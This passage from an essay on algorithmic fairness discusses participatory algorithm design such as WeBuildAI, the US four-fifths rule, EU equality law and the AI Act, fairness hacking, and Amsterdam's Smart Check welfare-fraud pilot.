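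The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as local poverty, travel time and the date of their last donation. A program used these answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen participants compared the model learned from their answers with the rule they had written, and ten of them chose the model while five chose the rule.

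The same person sometimes expressed different values under the two methods. One staff member gave priority to poor areas when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she compared cases, because the cases reminded her of daily operations. She kept the second version. Her idea of fairness therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked for it.

For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. An imaginary choice between shelters A, B and C shows how much these weights can matter.

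| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | B, C, A |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | A, B, C |
| Volunteers | 19 | A, B, C |
| Donors | 11 | A, C, B |

B wins with 135 points to A's 108, although three of the four groups put A first. If each group had 25 votes, A would win by 150 to 100.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the food, compared with 5% under the staff's choices. The food would also have gone to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median journey would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The fairer allocation didn't require longer drives in this simulation, but Lee and colleagues had not yet tried the system in daily use.

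The simulation doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, though it didn't favour poorer areas. A single engineer who cared about poverty might also have written a rule as good as the participants' one. The evidence that participation increased trust is more direct, since all the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

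### The four-fifths rule

Law can bind people to a compromise they took no part in making. In 1978 four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The company would meet the threshold if it hired 48% of the women.

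A panel in California devised the 0.8 threshold in the early 1970s, and the personnel consultant Dan Biddle describes it as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Fairness does not change suddenly at that point. The size of a disparity also depends on how it is measured. A company that hires 90% of men and 75% of women has the same 15-point gap as the first company but passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though it rejects women 2.5 times as often as men.

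The ratio is also less reliable for small groups. A firm that hires 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women has a ratio of 0.75, but two groups with equal chances would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the same ratio at a firm that hires 1,200 of 2,000 men and 900 of 2,000 women. To account for this, the guidelines let agencies consider statistical significance as well.

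The rule's threshold, like a speed limit, is arbitrary within a range, but a value far outside that range would be a mistake. The rule is still useful because employers know in advance what will attract attention. Failing the test doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The employer can defend its selection method as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicants can reply that a less harmful method would work equally well.

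The four-fifths rule is losing its official support. It belongs to disparate-impact law, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a group without good reason, even unintentionally. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, has moved its enforcement away from such cases, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. It has also sent a plan to withdraw the disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, though according to the National Law Review this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact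 cases (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

These decisions change agency practice more than the law itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. The guidelines never had the force of a statute, because the EEOC can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines on disparate-impact liability are unconstitutional, but DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact.

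The data needed for monitoring may become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending companies' reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Seyfarth. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes a separate proposal to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. These changes would make regulators less likely to find out if a company hires women at 0.75 times the rate of men.

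### European equality law and the AI Act

Under European equality law, a neutral rule counts as indirect discrimination if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold, and courts decide case by case what counts as a disadvantage and what justifies it.

The *Seymour-Smith* case concerned a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths test. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap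 had persisted long enough to matter, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. Judging by context let the courts give weight to a gap that the four-fifths test would have missed, but it also means employers can't be sure beforehand which gaps will count.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps this approach. It classifies many systems for hiring and for assessing public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must check the training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they can't detect or correct bias without it. But the Act sets no numerical threshold or fairness criterion, so a city like Amsterdam would still have to choose its own. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying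 them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare.

### Choosing the metric after the results

An organisation with several fairness definitions can wait for the results and report only the most flattering one, which Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff call "fairness hacking". Smart Check's first version wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch people than of Dutch people, but a developer could have reported only the false discovery rate, on which Dutch people did worse, and denied any bias against migrants. Amsterdam supplied figures for eight demographic groupings, so with four definitions there were 32 results to choose from. Nothing suggests that the city selected results this way. It applied the definition it had announced, and stopped when it couldn't show that the model was fair.

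One safeguard is to fix the criterion, the groups and the acceptable gap in advance. Evidence that this helps comes mainly from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

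However, people who commit to an idea of fairness too early may regret it. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue that people should see the trade-offs of each idea before they choose one. In their lending example, a lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit while doing as much as possible for the worse-off group, but less than 75% if it removed the difference in benefit between the groups altogether.

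The organisation can follow both recommendations if it uses different data for each step. It can use old records to explore the trade-offs with the people affected, publish the chosen criterion and tolerance, and then test the system on new cases. If it later changes the criterion, it should publish the original result too.

### Consultation without power

Amsterdam's Participation Council could give advice but had no veto. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder and classed consultation without decision-making power as tokenism. The Participation Council did have some influence, since the city removed variables it had criticised. But 20 months passed between its advice to stop and the alderman's decision, which followed a disappointing pilot and similar advice from Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital-rights advocate. The elected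 city council also had little say. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

People can also influence an outcome without having any say over the options they choose from. From 2011 San Francisco let families rank any of its 72 public elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe why the school board voted in 2018 to replace this system. Families' rankings followed existing racial and economic divisions, so the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. Parents without a car or a nearby bus route could not realistically choose a distant school. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, which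 families could not ask for by ranking existing schools.

Ignoring people's views in one consultation can make the next one harder. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results may lead to "participation fatigue", a point it traces to Arnstein. In a separate Amsterdam pilot, the city set aside €30,000 for participation, put both critics and supporters of AI on a 15-person panel, and required bidders in its tender to help people give their views (ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development*). Such commitments make a consultation harder to skip, though officials can still ignore its conclusions.

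A duty to publish reasons goes a little further, because officials then have to answer objections in public. Smart Check's entry on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives its purpose and lists the assessments the city carried out. A register entry alone may leave a lot out. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six people used register information to map who was responsible for another system, Avola. They added missing organisations and links, and raised questions that the register didn't answer.

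Fuller disclosure has had clearer results. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse its code and ran the newsroom's tests on the real data, which is how outsiders discovered the bias against parents. But mandatory publication can fail if companies decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools, with the results posted online. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18.

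### Leaving out the people who bear the errors

The people who eat the food took no part in WeBuildAI. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who rarely know where their food comes from. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. But a food pantry's manager may want large, regular deliveries, while a hungry person may care more about whether the pantry is within walking distance. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit clients and minorities next time.

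Representation by broad group can also miss people. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes report that a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam, which the city has since abandoned, fell especially hard on migrant mothers in deprived areas. A panel that included a migrant man and a Dutch mother might not have noticed this. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have spotted the problem before deployment by examining the algorithm's categories and the history of Dutch welfare.

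A right to contest decisions helps people whom the negotiators overlooked. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office stopped paying Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there spied on her visitors. She went to court and won. But appeals work only if courts look critically at the authorities' case. In the later child-benefit scandal, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the highest administrative court upheld the tax office's harsh approach until 2019.

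Individual appeals are also a poor way to find bias. A woman can show that an investigator had no reason to suspect her, but she can't tell from her own case whether the model flags women more often than men. Organisations can bring broader challenges. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting benefit fraud, after civil-society groups sued. The court found that the system was not transparent enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

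Scheduled reviews can find patterns that individuals can't see. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it gave up the model only after journalists exposed the problem. Amsterdam planned a pilot with an evaluation at the end, and stopped within months. A contrast between two cities is weak evidence. Still, one test before launch isn't enough. Amsterdam's Smart Check model had looked fair by nationality, but no longer did when the city used it on new applicants.

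### Keeping refusal possible

Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose that developers negotiate with everyone a system affects, starting before they design it. The participants must be free then to conclude that nobody needs the system, and if they do, the developers should not build it. Amsterdam didn't offer its Participation Council that choice about Smart Check. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the project. If he is right, the council could affect how the city built Smart Check but could not stop the city from building it.

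Refusal matters because a choice between two models shows only which one people prefer. Welfare recipients who choose the model with fewer wrongful investigations haven't agreed that the city should use either. In the survey by Harrison and colleagues, Americans often preferred a human judge to both bail models. People can also refuse by leaving. *Power to the People?* (2022) treats abstaining as a possible form of participation, and the Participation Council stopped working with the city after six months. A report that counted the council's three meetings as successful engagement would have overlooked that refusal.

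Those affected should not necessarily have a veto. Taxpayers and other claimants also have an interest in finding serious fraud, and a group could use a veto to protect an unfair advantage. Refusing a system isn't neutral either, because without Smart Check, Amsterdam's applicants face caseworkers with biases of their own. A reasonable compromise is to let elected representatives decide, provided that having no system is an option from the start and that they receive evidence on how well the existing process works and the affected group's objections.

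Some options, such as investigating only migrants, should be ruled out no matter how many people support them. Lee and colleagues recognise that participants may hold unacceptable opinions, and suggest limiting their choices to rules that everyone could justify to one another. Philosophers who defend fair procedures also need to set limits.

The options should also include other uses of the money. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, wondered whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents personally. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.
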